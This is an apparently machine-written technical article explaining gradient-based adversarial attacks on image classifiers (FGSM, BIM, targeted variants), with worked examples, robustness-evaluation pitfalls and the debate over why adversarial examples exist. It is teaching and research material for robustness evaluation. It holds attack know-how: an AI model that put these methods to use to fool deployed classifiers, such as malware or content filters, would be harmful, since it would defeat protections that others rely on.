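# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and expectation over transformation

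## What the attacks compute, and how their success is measured

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a machine-learning model's own derivatives to find a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

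The four main methods all work on versions of one optimisation problem. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) adds random starting points to BIM. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises over many random views of the input, so that the change still works when, for example, the input is photographed.

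### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. It outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1, using p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). People read these as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one.

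The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on an image whose correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out as

L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

A loss near 0 means that almost all the probability sits on the correct class.

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights, θ. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack does the reverse on both counts: it freezes the weights, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The same algorithm, backpropagation, supplies both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. The input gradient ∇ₓL has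 one entry for each input value, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the value rises. For cross-entropy, it works out as

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

Following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to the probability the model already assigns to that class.

For example, suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the loss is −log 0.665 ≈ 0.408. Suppose also that brightening one pixel lowers the cat logit at a rate of 3 per unit of brightness, raises the dog logit at a rate of 5 and doesn't change the fox logit. That pixel's entry in the gradient is (0.665 − 1)(−3) + 0.245 × 5 ≈ 2.23. Multiplying this by a brightness increase of 0.03 gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.067.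 The actual rise is 0.072, even if the logits change linearly. The gradient is the slope of the loss at one point, so predictions based on it become less accurate as an attack moves further from that point.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ to add to the image:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation δ, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. The second condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range for an image.

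Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into a single expression:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

The attacker's problem is the inner maximisation over S, the set of allowed perturbations. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks computed against its current weights. FGSM approximates the inner maximisation crudely, and PGD does so more thoroughly.

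The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack uses the loss as a good but imperfect stand-in. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have more. A cross-entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees the right label, and between those two values either outcome is possible. An attack that raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore fails, even though it triples the loss, because the label is still correct.

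*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as possible within a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks.

### Norms and budgets

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single input value, max |δ_i|. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(Σ δ_i²). An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε, however many pixels there are. An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

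A common ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the 0-to-1 scale one level is 1/255 and the budget is eight levels. An attack can change a colour value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, but it can only change a value of 250 to between 242 and 255, because 255 is the maximum.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both norms. The single conspicuous change is therefore smaller than the uniform shift under ℓ2, but almost 32 times as large under ℓ∞.

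A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but they justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

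Norm budgets assume that a perturbation with a small norm does not change the true content of the picture. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, go further and describe norm-bounded attackers as a highly limited model of real threats. Someone who wants to get malware past a filter, for example, does not care how many bytes change, provided the program still runs. The paper's defence of norm budgets is that the problem is at least well defined, and that a model which fails on it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. The second claim is plausible, but the paper presents it as a judgement, not a result. Even if it is true, passing the norm-bounded test does not show that a model would withstand other attacks.

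### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing ∇ₓL requires the model's weights. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack, and all four methods assume this setting by default. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much access with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except the keys.

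An attacker without the target model's weights can compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target. An attack transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was computed on. Attacks transfer surprisingly often, even between networks with different architectures and training data, and Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker who can query the target can train a substitute to imitate it. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks, which use the target's own weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred ones. When transferred attacks do better than white-box attacks, the likely cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial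 examples exist.

An untargeted attack maximises L(x + δ, y) and accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack instead *minimises* L(x + δ, t), where t is one chosen wrong class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted task is harder. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Which aim matters depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection the concern is a malicious program that passes as benign, while the opposite error may be of no interest. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the author states whether the attack was targeted.

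### Robust accuracy, and why it can only be too high

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Its true robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this for a typical network, because checking every permitted perturbation of even one image is intractable (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*). Researchers therefore run a particular attack and report the share of images still classified correctly.

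Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because an image counts as safe whenever the attack fails to change its label, even if a stronger attack would succeed. A successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low.

Authors compute the attack success rate in two ways, which differ in whether they include images that the model misclassified before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack changes the label on 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then 50%. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate, so they would also put the success rate at 50%, counting the 100 images that the model already got wrong as successes that needed no perturbation. An author who counts only the images that the model first got right would report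 400 out of 900, or 44%.

Researchers have often judged a model robust when the attack they tested it with was too weak. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed robust models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. Because AutoAttack is itself only a collection of attacks, its figures are also upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

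Random testing cannot establish robustness either, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. They describe robustness as a negative goal, since the defender has to show that *no* attack works. A mathematical proof would do this by giving a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. But proofs are much harder to obtain, and the best heuristic defences have far better estimated robustness than any provable defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes an easier safeguard, a kind of unit test for attacks. The tester modifies the task around a clean image so that an adversarial example definitely exists within the budget, and then runs the attack. If the attack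 cannot find that example, its failures elsewhere are no evidence of robustness. Passing the test rules out only this one kind of mistake in the evaluation.

Comparing models at a single ε can also mislead, because robust accuracy falls at different speeds for different models as the budget grows, and the curves can cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the one used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all ten models tested moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. A claim that one model is more robust than another needs to include the norm and the budget, and preferably the whole curve.

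### The unit of cost, and the first attack

Each gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which carries the derivatives back to the pixels. This pair of passes is the natural unit for measuring how much compute these methods use. FGSM uses one pair per image. An attack that takes 50 steps from each of 20 random starting points uses 1,000 pairs, plus some forward passes to check the labels. Running time in seconds is a poorer measure because it depends on the hardware, and a count of iterations leaves out restarts and internal searches. Some authors count each pass separately as a query, so a limit of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 steps. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how the AttackBench software enforces such a limit by wrapping the model in an interface that counts every forward and backward pass.

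A thorough test with PGD can take about as much computation as training the model. Doldo and colleagues estimate that running 1,000 steps of PGD on every image in ImageNet's test set takes as many passes through the model as 100 epochs of training, where an epoch is one run through all the training images. Many evaluations use the 50,000 validation images instead, and with about 1.28 million training images, the figure is then closer to 40 epochs.

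Cost was also the trouble with the method that started the field. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep image networks in 2013. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, they picked a wrong class t and looked for a new image x′ with valid pixel values that minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + L(x′, t)

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, the second pulls it towards class t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss surface curves, and repeated the optimisation with different values of c until they had the closest image that still fooled the network. This method found adversarial examples reliably, but every image needed several complete optimisations, each with many passes through the model. Training on adversarial examples requires new ones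 throughout the run, so Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, judged L-BFGS impractical for that purpose and looked for an attack that needed only one gradient.

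## The fast gradient sign method: one step

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 replaces the network's loss with its linear approximation, which anyone can maximise by hand, and uses the answer on the real network. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). Close to x, the loss nearly follows its tangent:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every |δ_i| at or below ε. The sum has one term per input value, and the ℓ∞ limit restricts each value separately, so the attacker can choose each δ_i without regard to the others. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where g_i is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|g_i|. Putting the choices together gives the fast gradient sign method:

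x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|g_i|, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most sensitive one. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

If any values of x′ fall below 0 or above 1, the attacker clips them back into the valid range. The clipped step is still optimal for the linear approximation. For example, a pixel at 0.99 that should rise by 0.03 rises by only 0.01, the largest increase the range allows. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks in which clipping is optional. Two FGSM results at the same ε may therefore come from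 slightly different attacks.

### A worked example with four inputs

Take a linear classifier with the score s = w·x + b, which chooses the positive class when s is above 0. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5, and let the input be x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), whose correct class is positive. The score is

1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.4

so the classifier is right. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) ≈ 0.599 for the positive class, and the loss is −log P ≈ 0.513. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − P)w. Since 1 − P is positive, its signs are the opposite of the signs of w, namely (−, +, −, +).

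With ε = 0.15, FGSM gives x′ = (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.45). The change to each input lowers the score by 0.15 times the size of its weight, for a total of 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. The new score is −0.2, so the classifier is wrong. Any ε above 0.1 is enough to cause this error.

The loss rises by 0.285, more than the 0.241 predicted by the tangent. No other permitted step would raise it further, because the loss depends on the input only through the score, and no permitted change lowers the score by more than 0.6. FGSM therefore solves the attacker's problem exactly for logistic regression, but only approximately for a deep network.

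Random changes of the same size are much less effective. If a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by 0.15, the average change in the score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.35. Three of the 16 possible sign patterns lower the score by more than 0.4 and so change the label.

### Other norms and chosen targets

Under an ℓ2 limit, the inputs compete for the budget. The best direction for the linear approximation is the gradient itself, and the attack becomes

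x′ = x + ε ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* calls the ℓ2 version of this step the fast gradient method. It changes an input more when the score is more sensitive to that input. In the example above, the FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.3. An ℓ2 step of the same length changes the four inputs by about −0.26, +0.13, −0.06 and +0.06, and lowers the score by 0.70, compared with 0.6 for FGSM.

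*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) adds an ℓ1 version, which limits the total size of all the changes. The attacker changes the input with the largest gradient until it reaches the edge of its valid range, then moves on to the next, until the total reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.6, the attacker in the example moves the first input from 0.6 to 0 and lowers the score by 1.2, twice as much as with FGSM.

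To compare the three attacks, Huang and colleagues set the ℓ2 limit to ε√d and the ℓ1 limit to εd for an input with d values. These are the ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of a full FGSM perturbation. They attacked networks that play four Atari games from the screen image, and the ℓ1 attack reduced the scores most. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one. Part of its advantage comes from the ℓ1 limit, which permits every perturbation the other two limits permit, and more.

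Even the ℓ∞ attack often cut the score by half or more at ε = 0.001. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered screen as an ordinary image file would erase the change. The attacker must therefore be able to feed unrounded numbers to the network.

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class t, which reverses the sign of the step:

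x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

With only two classes, the targeted attack is the same as the untargeted one. With more classes, the two attacks can change a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel in the earlier cat photograph raises the dog logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. An untargeted attack brightens this pixel because dog is a wrong answer, while an attack aimed at fox darkens it because dog competes with fox. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often target the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is almost certainly not the true one.

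### Why more inputs help the attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the strength of such a small step to the number of inputs. If a linear model has n weights with an average magnitude of m, FGSM changes its score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ limit stays at ε. In the four-input example, m is 1 and n is 4, so the change is 0.15 × 1 × 4 = 0.6.

Random noise of the same size changes the score less, because its contributions partly cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the standard deviation of the change in the score is ε√(Σw_i²), or εm√n when all the weights have the same size. In that case, an attack changes the score √n times as much as typical noise does.

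For example, on a small colour image with 3,072 input values, weights of ±0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the attack moves the score by 0.96. Random signs move it by about 0.017, so the attack's effect is 55 times as large. With four inputs the ratio can be at most 2, and it was 1.7 in the four-input example because the weights were unequal. This is why random changes sometimes worked there.

The factor of √n is the maximum of the general ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero. High dimension helps the attacker when the model's sensitivity is spread over many inputs, as it tends to be in image models.

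Cancellation also limits how well training on random noise defends a network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with noise of size ε added to every pixel. FGSM still fooled the network trained with one kind of noise on 86.2% of digits and the network trained with another kind on 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on models ranging from logistic regression to maxout networks, which are deep networks whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

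| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits. Random guessing between two classes gives an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 99% means the attack made the model choose the wrong class almost every time. With ten classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the deep networks did about as badly as guessing, but with average confidence above 96%.

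The budgets in the table are large and not all on the same scale. The 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the original pixel range and cannot be compared directly with the modern 8/255.

The paper also used FGSM with a far smaller change on GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier. At ε = 0.007, the attack changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. This ε matches the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. This is a single example, and the paper gives no success rate for ImageNet.

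Kurakin and colleagues later tested FGSM on ImageNet with a standard Inception v3 model. The model misclassified about 22% of clean images and about 63% to 69% of attacked ones, so the attack added somewhat more than 40 percentage points to the error rate and left about a third of the images correctly classified. The error rate changed little as the budget increased from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255.

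### Where a single step fails

The exact change in the loss along the attack's path is

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ δ · ∇L(x + tδ) dt

The change in loss is the slope in the direction of δ, averaged over the path from x to x + δ. FGSM makes this slope as steep as possible at the start, where t = 0, but uses no information about the rest of the path. If the loss surface bends, the slope may shrink along the way or turn negative. If it turns negative, the full step lands past the peak, where the loss is lower than it was partway along, and possibly lower than at x.

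Kurakin and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens on real networks. They measured Inception v3's accuracy on images moved one step towards the least likely class. It was 30.8% at a budget of 2 levels, 27.2% at 4 and at 8, and 29.5% at 16. An ideal attack cannot get weaker as its budget grows, because every change permitted at 8 levels is also permitted at 16. This attack got weaker because the method always uses the entire budget.

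To avoid overshooting, the attacker can try several shorter steps from x in the same direction and keep the best. Each one needs only one additional forward pass. This doesn't fix a bad direction, since the gradient's signs may change for many pixels a short distance from x. Correcting them requires a new gradient.

FGSM also fails where the gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero gives no direction. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a game-playing network that always picks the move with the highest estimated value. For most inputs, a tiny change does not affect its choice, so the gradient is zero. To get a nonzero gradient, they applied softmax to the estimated values when computing the attack and left the network unchanged.

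*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes FGSM as a weak attack by current standards, though still highly effective against models that haven't been trained to resist attacks. Withstanding FGSM is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too *linear*. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. This explanation, published in 2014, contradicted the one Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013. They thought that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered throughout the space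 of images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals, and that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks makes such pockets possible.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered evidence for this view beyond the attack itself. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for a digit, the network's logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled broad, continuous ranges of ε instead of isolated pockets. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. Agreement was only 54.3% between the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points. This difference would be expected if the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier.

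The evidence counts against the idea of tiny pockets and shows that networks are linear enough for one step to succeed. It does not show that linearity makes them vulnerable, because a more nonlinear network might be just as easy to fool with a longer search.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the counting argument. They point out that the original score w·x and the effect of the perturbation both grow with n, and that their ratio stays constant if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at both sizes. Fooling 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Divided by image width, both come to about 0.16, so each pixel had to change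 by about the same amount even though the larger images had fifty times as many inputs.

They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the right half grey at the decision boundary and then the other colour, so a person would also say the class had changed. This refutes the 2014 paper's strongest statement, that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not its weaker statement that a linear model *can* have them if it has enough inputs.

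In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can separate two classes well on the sheet but be tilted so that it lies close to the sheet. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. The tilt barely reduces ordinary accuracy because no training image lies off the sheet. The boundary may be perfectly flat, so this explanation is compatible with linearity, but it attributes adversarial examples to the boundary's angle.

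I think the disagreement with the counting argument is about how closely the original image aligns with the weights, not whether dimension matters.

The enlarged digits keep the same strokes, so each added pixel contributes as much to the right answer as to the attack. In a network with random weights, however, the contributions of the original pixels mostly cancel, as noise does, and only those of the attacker's changes add up.

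Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that, with high probability, one gradient step of roughly constant length flips the sign of the network's output. Their inputs have d values and an ℓ2 length of √d, so the step's size relative to the input shrinks like 1/√d, or about 2% for 3,072 values, up to a constant factor. One step is enough because the output and the length of its gradient both stay near a constant size as d grows, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. An earlier proof in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers deeper random networks whose layers get narrower, but it needs many small steps. Bubeck and colleagues say their theorem confirms the linearity hypothesis theoretically, but it applies only to random weights,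 and training aligns the weights with the data.

The most direct measurement of linearity in trained networks comes from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A network built from ReLUs, units that output either their input or zero, is exactly linear within each of many regions and changes slope at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line. They applied it to the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version and to a line of the same length in a random direction. Both lines crossed many borders, so the networks were not strictly linear around the images. For normally trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many borders as the random one. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed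 no more borders than the random one.

Counting borders cannot show whether the hypothesis is true, since the gradient may change very little at each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the hypothesis needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way. The average error was above 250%, and they conclude that the tangent is a poor approximation and that the hypothesis is false.

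That is strong evidence against treating a network as one large flat plane, but weaker evidence against the idea behind FGSM. The integral above depends only on the gradient's component along the attack's path, which can stay positive even while the gradient changes enormously in other directions. The single step had also succeeded in every case that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions over the same distance. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because if linearity itself made networks vulnerable, these networks should have been the easiest to fool. The FGSM derivation suggests why they are not. The predicted damage is ε times the sum of the slopes, so it is large when the function is steep in many inputs, and even a perfectly linear function is safe if it is nearly flat.

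Later experiments partly support the linearity hypothesis. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) removed the ReLUs from the later layers of image networks and found that attacks computed on the more linear versions transferred better to other models. The paper calls the hypothesis "partially verified", although the result bears more on why attacks transfer than on why they exist. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy under attack, and that its effect is stronger when combined with the requirement that the output probabilities sum to one. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) points to plots in which the decision boundaries near CIFAR-10 images look almost straight. A straight boundary does not imply a constant gradient, so those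 plots do not contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) propose a different cause of adversarial examples in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*. They suggest that training shrinks a network's error toward zero at almost every point, but the largest error does not shrink at the same rate, so points with large errors remain near points with small ones. They acknowledge that this does not explain why attacks transfer between architectures.

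A more recent proposal gives linearity a different role. Many researchers think that networks represent features, such as the presence of fur or a wheel, as directions in their internal activations, and that they store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can exploit this interference by nudging many features that overlap with the intended one, so that small effects add up much as they do across pixels in the εmn argument. It claims its experiments strongly imply that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and suggests more tentatively that it may be the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)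 develops a similar account, but notes that researchers do not yet know whether networks use the interference or suppress it with their nonlinear parts. There is still no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

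## The basic iterative method: many small steps

FGSM fails when the gradient's signs change between the original image and the end of the step. The basic iterative method (BIM) deals with this by taking a short step, computing a new gradient there, and repeating. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) as a straightforward extension of FGSM. Many later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM.

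The attack works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇ₓL(x_k, y).
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value, and to the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In one line, this is

x_{k+1} = clip(x_k + α sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)))

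BIM clips each new image relative to the original image, not the previous one, so no pixel changes by more than ε in total, however many steps the attack takes. With a single step and α = ε, BIM is the same as FGSM with clipping.

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one brightness level out of 255 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε also in levels. At ε = 16, the attack takes 20 steps, so it needs 20 times as many gradient computations as FGSM. A pixel needs 16 steps in the same direction to reach its limit. Each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so the four extra steps let a pixel move the wrong way twice and still finish at the limit. The formula is a rule of thumb that lets pixels reach the limit without making the experiments require too much computation.

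*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses a step size of α = ε/T for an attack of T steps. A pixel then changes by the full ε only if all T steps move it in the same direction. If one step out of ten goes the other way, the pixel changes by only 80% of ε. Two papers that report I-FGSM results at the same ε may therefore have used attacks that change the image by different amounts.

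### A worked example with two pixels

Let u and v be the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that the loss is

L(u, v) = u + 0.2v − 2uv

The gradient is (1 − 2v, 0.2 − 2u). At the starting point (0, 0) it equals (1, 0.2), so FGSM raises both pixels by the full amount and lands on (1, 1). This lowers the loss from 0 to −0.8, although the attack was meant to increase it. Raising either pixel alone would increase the loss, but raising both makes the term −2uv negative, and that term has zero gradient at (0, 0). A shorter step in the same direction raises the loss to only 0.18 at most, when u and v are both 0.3.

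BIM with α = 0.25 takes this path:

| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.175 | (0.5, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −0.8) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.075 | (1.5, −1.3) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 | (2, −1.8) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 2.35 | (2.5, −1.8) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 2.8 | (3, −1.8) |

BIM's first step goes in the same direction as FGSM's. The second gradient has a negative entry for v, so BIM lowers v from the second step on. After step 4, clipping holds u at 1 while v continues to fall. The final loss of 2.8 is the highest in the permitted square.

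The steps have to be small enough for the new gradients to be useful. With α = 1, BIM moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −1.8), so the next step returns it to (0, 0). It then keeps alternating between those two points.

Even with small steps, an attack can get stuck at a point that doesn't have the highest loss in the square. The corner (−1, 1) has a loss of only 1.2, but both entries of the gradient there point out of the square, so an attack that reached it would stay there. BIM always starts at x and follows the same path, so running it again would give the same result. PGD adds random starting points for this reason.

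### Aiming at the least likely class

Some of ImageNet's classes are very similar. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another, which Kurakin and colleagues considered an uninteresting mistake. They therefore introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker first finds the class t that the model considers least probable for the clean image. Every step then lowers the loss for t:

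x_{k+1} = clip(x_k − α sign(∇ₓL(x_k, t)))

The target stays fixed, and the step size and number of steps are the same as for BIM. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the model mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

### Results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM was about equally effective at every budget up to ε = 32, after which the model's accuracy fell slowly to almost 0 at ε = 128. BIM was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 but did not improve at larger ones. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

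The results at the largest budgets reveal little about the model. At ε = 128, FGSM makes images unrecognisable to people too, and an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey rectangle. Perfect attacks therefore exist at that budget, and BIM stopped improving because its search failed to find them. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of at most 16 for their remaining experiments, including those with printed photographs.

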